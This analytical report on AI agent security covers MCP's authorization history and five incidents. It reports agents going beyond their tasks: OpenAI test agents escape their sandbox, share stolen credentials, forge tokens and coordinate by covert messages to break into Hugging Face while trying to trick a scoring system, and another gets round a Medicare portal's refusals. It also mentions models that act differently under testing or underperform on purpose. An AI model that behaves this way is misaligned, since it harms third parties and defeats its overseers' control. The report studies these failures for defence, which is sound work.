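MCP has had five versions in 21 months, some of which undid earlier work. The November 2025 version added experimental support for long-running tasks. Eight months later, after use in real systems revealed problems with the design, the maintainers moved the feature out of the core protocol and changed how it worked. Anyone who had built on the first design had to rewrite that part. A developer who followed the authorization rules in March 2025 would also have had to revisit them in June, November and the following July.

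Zhou and colleagues suggest that this rapid change may help explain why servers follow the rules unevenly. That is probably true for registration, where MCP's advice has changed, but it is a poor explanation for the faulty use of PKCE, which MCP has required in every version since March 2025.

Standards bodies face a similar difficulty because they can't easily standardise a system whose parts are still in doubt. In November 2025, a year after MCP's first specification, the IETF met in Montreal. One of the organisers of a discussion on agents later wrote an IETF blog post about the effort to work out which parts of agent systems needed standards at all.

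### Did the tools already exist?

Many of the security tools that agents need are older than the agents, so it is only partly true that security tools arrive late. NIST makes this argument about OAuth and SPIFFE, and MCP's history supports it, since several protections that MCP added one at a time had been available for OAuth for years.

| Protection | Published for OAuth | Added to MCP |
|---|---|---|
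| PKCE | 2015 | March 2025 |
| Resource indicators, which request a token for one particular server | 2020 | June 2025 |
| Issuer identification, which shows which login system sent a reply | 2022 | July 2026 |

Tabata, writing for the foundation that hosts MCP, argues that the July revision applied established ideas about authorization to agents and introduced no fundamentally new ones. A company that already employs OAuth specialists should recognise most of the changes.

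MCP's designers were able to publish login rules in 141 days because they reused OAuth instead of inventing a login system. But OAuth came with assumptions that suited earlier software. An ordinary application may use only one or two login systems, so it is unlikely to confuse a reply from one with a reply from another. Dana's assistant might connect to twenty servers with twenty login systems, one of them malicious. According to Model Context Protocol, this makes mix-up attacks, which exploit that confusion, more prevalent in MCP. The remedy had existed since 2022, but it became much more important when one client began connecting to many servers.

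The argument that the tools already exist is strong inside one company but much weaker between companies, where Reece found no widely deployed way to check a whole chain of delegation. A reader from Hushmesh, another company with a rival design, argues in a comment on NIST's post that a service accepting an outside agent also has to trust the operators, key management and policy systems behind it. These dependencies add up as more organisations join the chain, and existing identity standards can identify the agent without showing whether those operators and systems deserve trust.

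### Can a security standard come too early?

A standard written quickly can also make a bad design hard to remove. In March 2025, MCP's specification strongly recommended dynamic client registration. By the time Zhou and colleagues showed how often servers implemented it incorrectly, nearly half of the servers that supported OAuth advertised the feature.

MCP replaced its recommendation of dynamic registration after eight months and deprecated the feature after sixteen. Because deprecated features stay in the specification for at least a year, dynamic registration will remain there until at least July 2027, 28 months after it first appeared. Operators may keep it running longer.

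Waiting for a better design might still have been worse. Developers who lacked an easy way to register would probably have used API keys or left out logins altogether. An attacker who exploits dynamic registration usually has to trick a user into approving a request, whereas anyone can use a server that has no login. The better design was also unfinished. Parecki and Smith (2026) published a new version of their IETF draft, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, on 6 July 2026. MCP's revision three weeks later still referred developers to version 00, although version 02 was available.

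MCP's maintainers now want new features to start as optional extensions, so that developers can test them before any enter the core protocol. A standard for spending limits could begin this way. Mistakes would affect only the companies that chose to try it, and the designers could correct them before everyone depended on the format. But until the standard was widespread, company C would often have to turn away agents that didn't support it or accept their payments without checking the limit.

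## What went wrong in recent incidents involving agents?

Companies are already running agents while these standards remain unfinished, and some of the resulting failures have become public. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to examine. In two, OpenAI's agents went beyond their task and entered other organisations' systems. In a third, a security startup used agents to get into Anthropic's business software. In the other two, criminals exploited the access that companies had given to AI products, one a chatbot called Drift and the other an internal tool at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Most of the details come from the companies involved, which have an interest in how the incidents look.

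### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

The agents had no authority over Hugging Face's systems, so they used other people's credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, all with write access to the platform, and shared them with other agents. Over the next three days, the agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to obtain credentials for Hugging Face's own production systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed later in July that the agents had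 also used exposed credentials for accounts on four other services.

A stolen credential for a shared connector did particular harm because its misconfigured permissions gave administrator access to several of Hugging Face's internal clusters, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents also obtained a key that Hugging Face used to sign tokens, which let them make valid tokens of their own. Short token lifetimes don't protect against this, and checking the signatures would not have exposed the forged tokens.

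OpenAI had also carelessly given many agents the same credential for an internal service that supplied software packages, and the agents used it to leave messages for each other. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 1,200 agents eventually exchanged about 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI missed several early signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message system and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the package service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, but the leaders of that response didn't realise how significant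 the messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Several of its security tools had produced warnings, but nothing combined them into one urgent alert as the attack developed. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Three days later, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but it didn't know whose model was responsible. It had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

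On 17 July, OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

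Neither company's own logs recorded the whole incident. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by matching its logs with the agents' logs, which it had recovered from a machine the agents were using as a base on another company's infrastructure. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's account. Matching the logs was a form of joint audit, but it depended on the agents having left their logs where Hugging Face could get them.

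Existing controls could have limited the attack at several points. A user token that expired quickly, or worked only with a private key, would have been little use to an agent that found it in a public dataset. Correct permissions on the shared connector would have kept the agents out of some clusters. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate with hindsight, so it may be optimistic.

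OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* was more sceptical, noting that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards and that a disclosure like this can also serve as marketing. The damage was fairly narrow, as the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the tests.

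An outside review supports much of OpenAI's account of what the agents did. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They disagreed with the early explanation that the agents' goal was to steal the test's answers. They found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that their main goal was to learn how the scoring system worked so they could trick it. But the review covers events only up to 13 July, so it can't explain why OpenAI took another week to discover that its agents were responsible.

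### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the Australian government learned that an agent had entered its Medicare statistics portal only because OpenAI sent an email.

In June 2026 OpenAI asked the agent to research public spending on medicines, again as part of an internal test. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusal. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and wrote files to an internal server. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) indicate that the agent used no account or password, so there was no credential to revoke and it was not acting with any user's permissions.

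The breach happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, while reviewing its agents' past behaviour after the Hugging Face incident, and notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI emailed the notification to a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws. Staff read it about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

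Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was right to complain about the delay. But the government's own systems had missed the breach, and he said the investigation would examine why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor" because the portal held no individual medical records. Both descriptions seem fair, since the agent did little damage but ignored a clear refusal from a government system. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI later apologised and announced an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks.

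The portal was an old system, and after the breach a minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Moving the data earlier might have prevented the breach. OpenAI could also have restricted which requests its test agents could send to outside websites. A standard agent identity would have helped less, because Services Australia might have used it to find out whose agent had visited, but only after somebody noticed a problem.

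Shared Signals wouldn't have sped up the warning either, because it requires the two organisations to have set up a connection. But OpenAI could have contacted the Australian Signals Directorate directly, as Services Australia did on 15 September, five days after the email.

### The stolen Drift tokens

Attackers in the Drift case used stolen access tokens, and no AI system misbehaved. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites, owned by the marketing software company Salesloft. Many customers had used OAuth to connect Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their sales records. Attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens for these connections, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to copy customers' data. CPO Magazine's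 *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* puts the number of affected customers at up to 700.

The attackers used permissions that customers had granted to Drift. Salesforce received valid tokens for an approved application, and the attackers did not exploit a flaw in its platform. Salesforce or a customer might have noticed an unusual amount of copying, but Salesloft was best placed to discover the token theft.

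In its first warning, on 20 August, Salesloft announced a security issue in Drift and asked customers to reconnect it to Salesforce, but didn't mention stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google's security researchers disclosed the theft on 26 August and initially described it as limited to Salesforce. Two days later, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. The attackers had also used Drift's tokens to read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August.

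The services that had issued the tokens could cancel them quickly once they knew about the theft. According to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*, Google revoked its tokens and disabled the connection to Drift, while Salesforce and Salesloft revoked theirs. But customers still had to find and replace the credentials for any other services they had connected to Drift.

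Short-lived tokens could have expired before August, provided the attackers couldn't renew them. Tying each token to a private key would also have helped if Salesloft had kept the keys where the attackers couldn't reach them. These are ordinary OAuth protections, and a product without AI could have lost the same tokens.

### Anthropic's suppliers

In the Anthropic case, the agents did what their operators wanted. Cathedral, a startup that does offensive and defensive cyber work for the US government, tried to break into Anthropic under a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. Its human researchers failed for several days, but its agents then found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

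The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that they had entered some of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. The agents didn't reach its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off Cathedral's access the same day. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post report, adds that Anthropic kept the affected services switched off until its suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. Cathedral had told the suppliers about the flaws but didn't name the suppliers publicly, for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the suppliers' software had more access to Anthropic's data than it needed.

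The two companies disagree about how serious the breach was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data, in line with industry practice. Both have commercial reasons for their positions, since Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic was preparing to go public. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, examined Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, but that the whole industry struggles with outside applications connected to company systems.

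The obvious precaution is to give each supplier's product narrower access. This would also work against human attackers, but agents make it more urgent because they may need less than a day to find a weakness that would have taken people weeks.

### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

The Binance theft was by far the most expensive of the five incidents. On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency, and the FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor.

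The attackers began with Binance's employees. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered installer, and Binance's security team found the infection and replaced the device. In September a second engineer interviewed with a fake employer, who gave him malicious software disguised as a test assignment, and Binance's security software didn't detect it. By 20 October the attackers were using an internal Binance AI tool to gain control of wallets belonging to the first engineer and a third employee, according to The Geek's *Как хакеры украли $6,3 млрд в криптовалюте*. Nine days later they entered the third employee's computer and started the theft.

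The AI tool was working inside Binance with authority the company had given it, so no outside service had a chance to refuse its requests. If the tool could do more than its ordinary work required, narrower permissions might have stopped the attackers at that step. If it needed all of its access, Binance would have had to recognise that the person directing it was an impostor. The rest of the preparation didn't require AI.

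Revoking the attackers' permissions was difficult. Binance's online wallet split the power to sign transactions so that no single private key existed for a thief to steal, but Binance says this also meant it had no single key to cancel those permissions immediately. Most of the transfers took about 20 minutes, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who is TraderTraitor, The North Korean Hacking Unit*. A spending limit or a compulsory delay on very large withdrawals would probably have helped more than a faster investigation.

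IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) reports that Binance first suggested, on 30 October, that a compromised engineer's laptop might have been the way in, but later found other possible entry points. Binance says that customers won't bear any losses and that about $2.85 billion has been frozen or intercepted, which leaves more than half of the stolen money unrecovered.

### How long did detection and warning take?

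| Incident | First known access | Who detected it, and when | When those affected got a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026, to production systems | Hugging Face, after about two days; OpenAI made the connection after nine | OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day |
| Medicare | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, after 54 days | 30 days after OpenAI's discovery |
| Drift | Between March and June 2025, to Salesloft; 8 August to customers' data | Salesloft, 12 days after the data theft began | Partial notice the same day; Google disclosed the theft six days later |
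| Anthropic | By early October 2026 | Anthropic, before Cathedral's report | Cathedral notified Anthropic and the suppliers in early October |
| Binance | September 2026, through the second engineer | Binance, by 30 October, at least four weeks later | Public statement by 30 October |

In the Hugging Face, Medicare and Drift cases, one organisation had evidence that another needed. Hugging Face could see the attack but not who was running the agents. OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't know the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Drift's customers could look for suspicious activity in their own accounts, but had to wait for someone else to tell them about the stolen tokens.

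Better detection wouldn't have been enough in the Medicare case. OpenAI spent 30 days investigating after it found the breach, and no revocation standard sets a deadline for a company to admit that its agent has entered someone else's system.

### Which failures could existing tools have prevented?

Failure to follow known security practices contributed to at least three of the five incidents. OpenAI gave many agents one credential, Hugging Face gave a connector too much access, and the Australian government kept data on an outdated portal. Salesloft failed to protect tokens that gave access to hundreds of customers' accounts. Binance probably belongs in this group too, because a company can control large withdrawals without knowing how an attacker got in. Anthropic may also belong, depending on how much access its suppliers' software needed.

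Failures between organisations made the Drift and Medicare incidents worse and delayed the explanation of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's case also began at a boundary between organisations, since Anthropic relied on suppliers to keep their software secure and then to confirm that they had fixed it. Shared revocation and logs would have helped most with Drift, where the companies already had a relationship. The kind of delegation chain Reece wants would have helped little at Hugging Face, because the agents had stolen valid credentials and a signing key.

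No current tool reliably addresses an agent's decision to go beyond its task. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents recognised the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but went on to weigh this against the goal of finding a solution. A sandbox is supposed to contain such an agent, but these agents found flaws that the sandbox's designers didn't know about. OpenAI later found in tests that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could make similar behaviour more than 100 times rarer. Even rare behaviour can matter, though, when a company runs millions of tasks.

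The receiving organisation has even fewer options. Services Australia could have blocked the Medicare agent with a more secure portal, but it had no way to ask what task OpenAI had given the agent or whether entering the portal was part of it.

### Why don't these cases give a rate?

The rate of incidents involving agents can't be calculated, because no count exists of the incidents or of the agents or tasks that could have produced them. Two serious incidents in 10,000 tasks would be alarming, while two in a billion might be better than human employees manage. Most companies couldn't say how many agents or tasks they have, since few keep an up-to-date list of their agents.

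The count of incidents is also incomplete. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search old records. The week before the breach became public, OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of misbehaving agents. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems. A company that searches carefully and publishes what it finds can therefore look more dangerous than one that doesn't search.

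The number of known incidents depends on what counts as one. The Hugging Face attack could be counted as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that took part, but the agents shared credentials and encouraged each other, so these weren't 700 independent failures. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These would make the known cases easier to compare but wouldn't show how many breaches have gone unnoticed.

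## Are agents being deployed faster than they are understood?

OpenAI took 54 days to discover that one of its own agents had entered Australia's Medicare portal. Cases like this lead many people to conclude that companies are deploying agents faster than anyone understands them. The argument has five premises:

1. The use of agents is growing quickly.
2. Developers can't reliably predict how their agents will behave.
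3. Organisations that run agents often don't know which ones they have or what those agents can reach.
4. Outsiders can't check what developers and operators claim about either.
5. All this knowledge is growing more slowly than the use of agents.

"Understand" has three senses in this argument, and an agent can be well understood in one and poorly in another. The developer of Dana's assistant may know that it almost never books the wrong flight, while her firm may have forgotten that the assistant can still open the expenses system. The travel company may be unable to check either fact.

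"Faster" is ambiguous too. Suppose a firm runs 100 agents and has good records for 30. A year later it runs 200 and has good records for 80. The share with good records has risen from 30% to 40%, but the number without them has risen from 70 to 120. The rise in that number probably matters more for security, since an attacker may need only one neglected agent.

### How quickly are agents spreading?

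Most measures of agent deployment are indirect. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, and "at least experimenting" could mean a single trial. The Index also catalogues 30 prominent agents, 24 of which were launched or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. The growth in downloads of MCP's libraries during 2026 is a poor guide to the number of agents.

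Use inside one AI company has grown much faster. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the figure in a list of criticisms of the company.

Agents are clearly spreading, but nobody has a reliable count of how many are in use.

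### Can developers predict what their agents will do?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend, as low. Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Its previous rating was "very low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

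METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

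The review assesses the risk of catastrophe rather than everyday errors such as booking the wrong flight, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are unpredictable in ordinary work. But if a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, we can't assume that a more capable successor will be safe too. Models are quickly becoming more capable, with METR's time horizons still doubling every few months.

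Developers may also struggle to tell how capable a model already is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concerns the danger of AI speeding up its own development. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area no longer help much, because the models score too close to the maximum.

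Even a harder test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has seen this in some scenarios and thinks it may be more common than researchers believe. A model might also underperform on purpose, for example to improve its chances of being deployed.

Rare behaviour is hard to catch for a simpler reason. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company describes searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber security tests and finding three incidents in which Claude had entered real outside systems. If incidents occurred at that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of catching one:

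1 − (1 − 3/141,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

A million runs would produce about 21 cases. Ordinary office work should produce far fewer, because these tests asked Claude to attack systems it had been told were simulated. But a developer that tests an agent a thousand times will usually miss anything this rare, while its customers may run the agent millions of times.

### How quickly does an assessment go out of date?

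The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares AISI's latest result with one from about eight months earlier.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Date of report | April 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, with automated protection |
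| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
| Successful attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: all 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

The April result was soon out of date. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. By November, OpenAI had a model that succeeded every time, at a median cost of $168.

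The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a protection for stored Windows credentials was off and that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services too easily. The router error weakens the result, but it also shows how hard it is to know what an agent can reach, because AISI made the error despite having specialist help with the network.

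Assessments of the same model can also differ. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In AISI's test, the model compromised a hardened network in every completed run. These findings don't contradict each other, because the targets differed and the router error helped the model in AISI's test. But a company that had read only Irregular's assessment would probably have underestimated the model.

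These tests measure what a model can do rather than what a deployed agent is likely to do. They still matter to companies that use agents because the model behind an agent can change after the agent is approved, a problem called identity drift. Nine of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index let customers choose between models from different providers, so a firm that approved an agent in July could be running a much more capable one by November without having reviewed its access. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

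### Do organisations know what their agents can reach?

Anthropic's investigation of its own agents suggests that even a developer can have difficulty finding out what its agents did. The tests behind the incidents came from an outside partner and were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts with the same problem, including a fourth incident from January. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR.

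Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), and Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents but no others as serious. That is fairly reassuring, although it depends on one version of Claude recognising misconduct by another. Anthropic could check past activity because it had kept the records.

Many organisations lack even an up-to-date list of their agents, and the products don't always help with oversight. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents they studied either had no usage monitoring or only told users when they reached a usage limit. Four could run on their own but had no documented way to stop them.

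Responsibility is often split as well. HubSpot's Breeze lets a business create an agent by filling in a template. HubSpot can't foresee every way businesses will use these agents, and the businesses can't inspect the model. By default an agent needs approval for its actions, but one that starts automatically, for example when a customer's record changes, can run without approval.

The evidence that agents are being deployed faster than they are understood is more direct than the evidence about developers, because much of it comes from organisations admitting to gaps in their own records. Most of these admissions, however, come from surveys that security vendors paid for.

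### What can outsiders check?

Staufer and colleagues tried to answer this question by collecting public information about the 30 agents they studied. They checked 45 fields per agent, eight of them about safety, evaluation and social impact. They found no public information for 135 (56%) of the 240 entries in those eight fields. The missing share was highest for agents that automate business tasks (66%) and lowest for chat products (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

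| What the researchers found in public sources | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Support for MCP | 20 |
| Results on tests of capability | 9 |
| A stable software name and network addresses for recognising the agent | 7 |
| Support for A2A | 6 |
| A safety evaluation of the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |
| Cryptographically signed web requests | 1 |

The four agents with their own safety evaluations were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers often published tests of only the underlying model. These tests leave out the tools, memory and permissions that turn a model into an agent, so they would be little help in predicting whether Dana's assistant might overspend.

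Two-thirds of the agents could connect to tools through MCP, but only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that a website could verify where they came from. Interoperability was therefore far more advanced for communication than for security. Six agents presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Amazon has threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser agent didn't identify itself.

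The index describes products as they were on 31 December 2025, and developers may have filled some of the gaps since. The researchers read documents and tried demonstrations but did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally, which are even harder for outsiders to examine.

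### Are most failures already well understood?

Many of the failures in this field come from old mistakes, such as shared passwords and excessive permissions. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by two sceptics of catastrophic predictions about technology, argues more broadly that new risks usually resemble old ones and that workable remedies are within reach. The essay claims no special expertise in AI, but NIST's identity specialists reach a similar view about agents' logins.

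Securing agents may not have to wait until researchers understand how models work. A company can replace a token that lasts four months with one that lasts ten minutes without knowing why a model chose a certain step, but it does need to know that the token exists. An engineer can understand why forgotten credentials are dangerous and still not know which ones her company's agents could find.

Agents also make the effects of old security mistakes harder to predict. NIST warns that even an agent with tightly limited permissions may exploit a software flaw or a forgotten credential. A weakness that employees have ignored for years could therefore become a problem as soon as an agent encounters it.

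### Is deployment how people learn?

Some weaknesses appear only in real use. Zhou and colleagues could measure faulty logins on MCP servers only because operators had put the servers online, and MCP's maintainers redesigned long-running tasks after problems emerged in real systems. Developers who waited for complete understanding would never deploy anything, and people don't hold other software to that standard.

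However, companies learn from deployment only if they look at what happened. Anthropic had the transcript of the January incident but took about seven months to find it. The incidents a company learns from can also harm others, as happened with Hugging Face.

Developers can learn a lot before general release. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI tested the model before OpenAI launched it, using a closed network where it couldn't harm anyone. A company can do something similar on a smaller scale by giving a new agent a few low-risk tasks and checking the logs before assigning more. This objection therefore supports only gradual deployment with good records.

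### Do developers know more than they publish?

Staufer and colleagues mark a field "none found" when they find no public information and "none" only when they can confirm that something is absent. Some of the 135 gaps may therefore reflect careful testing that developers did not publish.

Developers sometimes have reasons for secrecy. In November, METR also published a broader analysis of how quickly Anthropic is developing AI, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up their own work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder for others to check.

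That defence is reasonable when the question is what developers know, but it doesn't help the travel company, which can't rely on tests it has never seen. The private evidence isn't always more reassuring, either. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its risk report.

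Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI systems might try to undermine human control. She works at METR, but the essay gives her personal views. If she is right, complete disclosure would show outsiders how much developers know but wouldn't fill the gaps in that knowledge.

Outside evaluators are getting better access to AI companies' systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic has also promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such access depends on company policy, so a developer could withdraw it.

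### Do developers hold back?

AI companies sometimes delay or restrict new models to reduce security risks. Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company used the time to strengthen safeguards against hacking and let selected partners secure their systems first, and that it probably gave up much of a lead of several months by doing so. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on help with higher-risk hacking and extra vetting for users seeking broader access. Cotra reports that both companies also slowed some of their training to improve safety.

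These decisions show that developers don't release everything as soon as they can, but the decisions mostly concern a few very capable models and a few severe dangers. A four-month delay at Anthropic doesn't help a firm that has lost track of its own agents. The restraint is also largely voluntary. Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

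In September 2026, Amodei himself called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Critics suspect that AI companies make such calls for commercial reasons, for example to reduce the enormous sums they spend competing with each other. Even so, his statement is hard to reconcile with the view that voluntary restraint is already enough.

### What would count against the argument?

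The claim that agents are being deployed faster than they are understood is the hardest to test, because hardly anyone has measured understanding twice in the same way. An earlier AI Agent Index covered 2024, but Staufer and colleagues changed the inclusion criteria and the information they collected, so the two editions don't show a reliable trend. Collecting the same information again for the most popular agents of 2026 would help. If most of the missing safety information had been published and independent tests supported it, outsiders would be catching up.

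The best evidence developers could offer would be accurate predictions. Before release, a developer could publish how often it expects an agent to exceed its permissions, and an outside group could compare that figure with a year of logs. AISI's forecast about Zero Energy was wrong, but it was useful because anyone could see that it had failed. A run of accurate forecasts about increasingly capable agents would be strong evidence against the second premise.

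Organisations could compare their lists of agents with independent scans of their systems. If the scans kept finding few unlisted agents as the total number of agents grew, the third premise would look much weaker. Shorter delays between an incident and its discovery would also be evidence against it.
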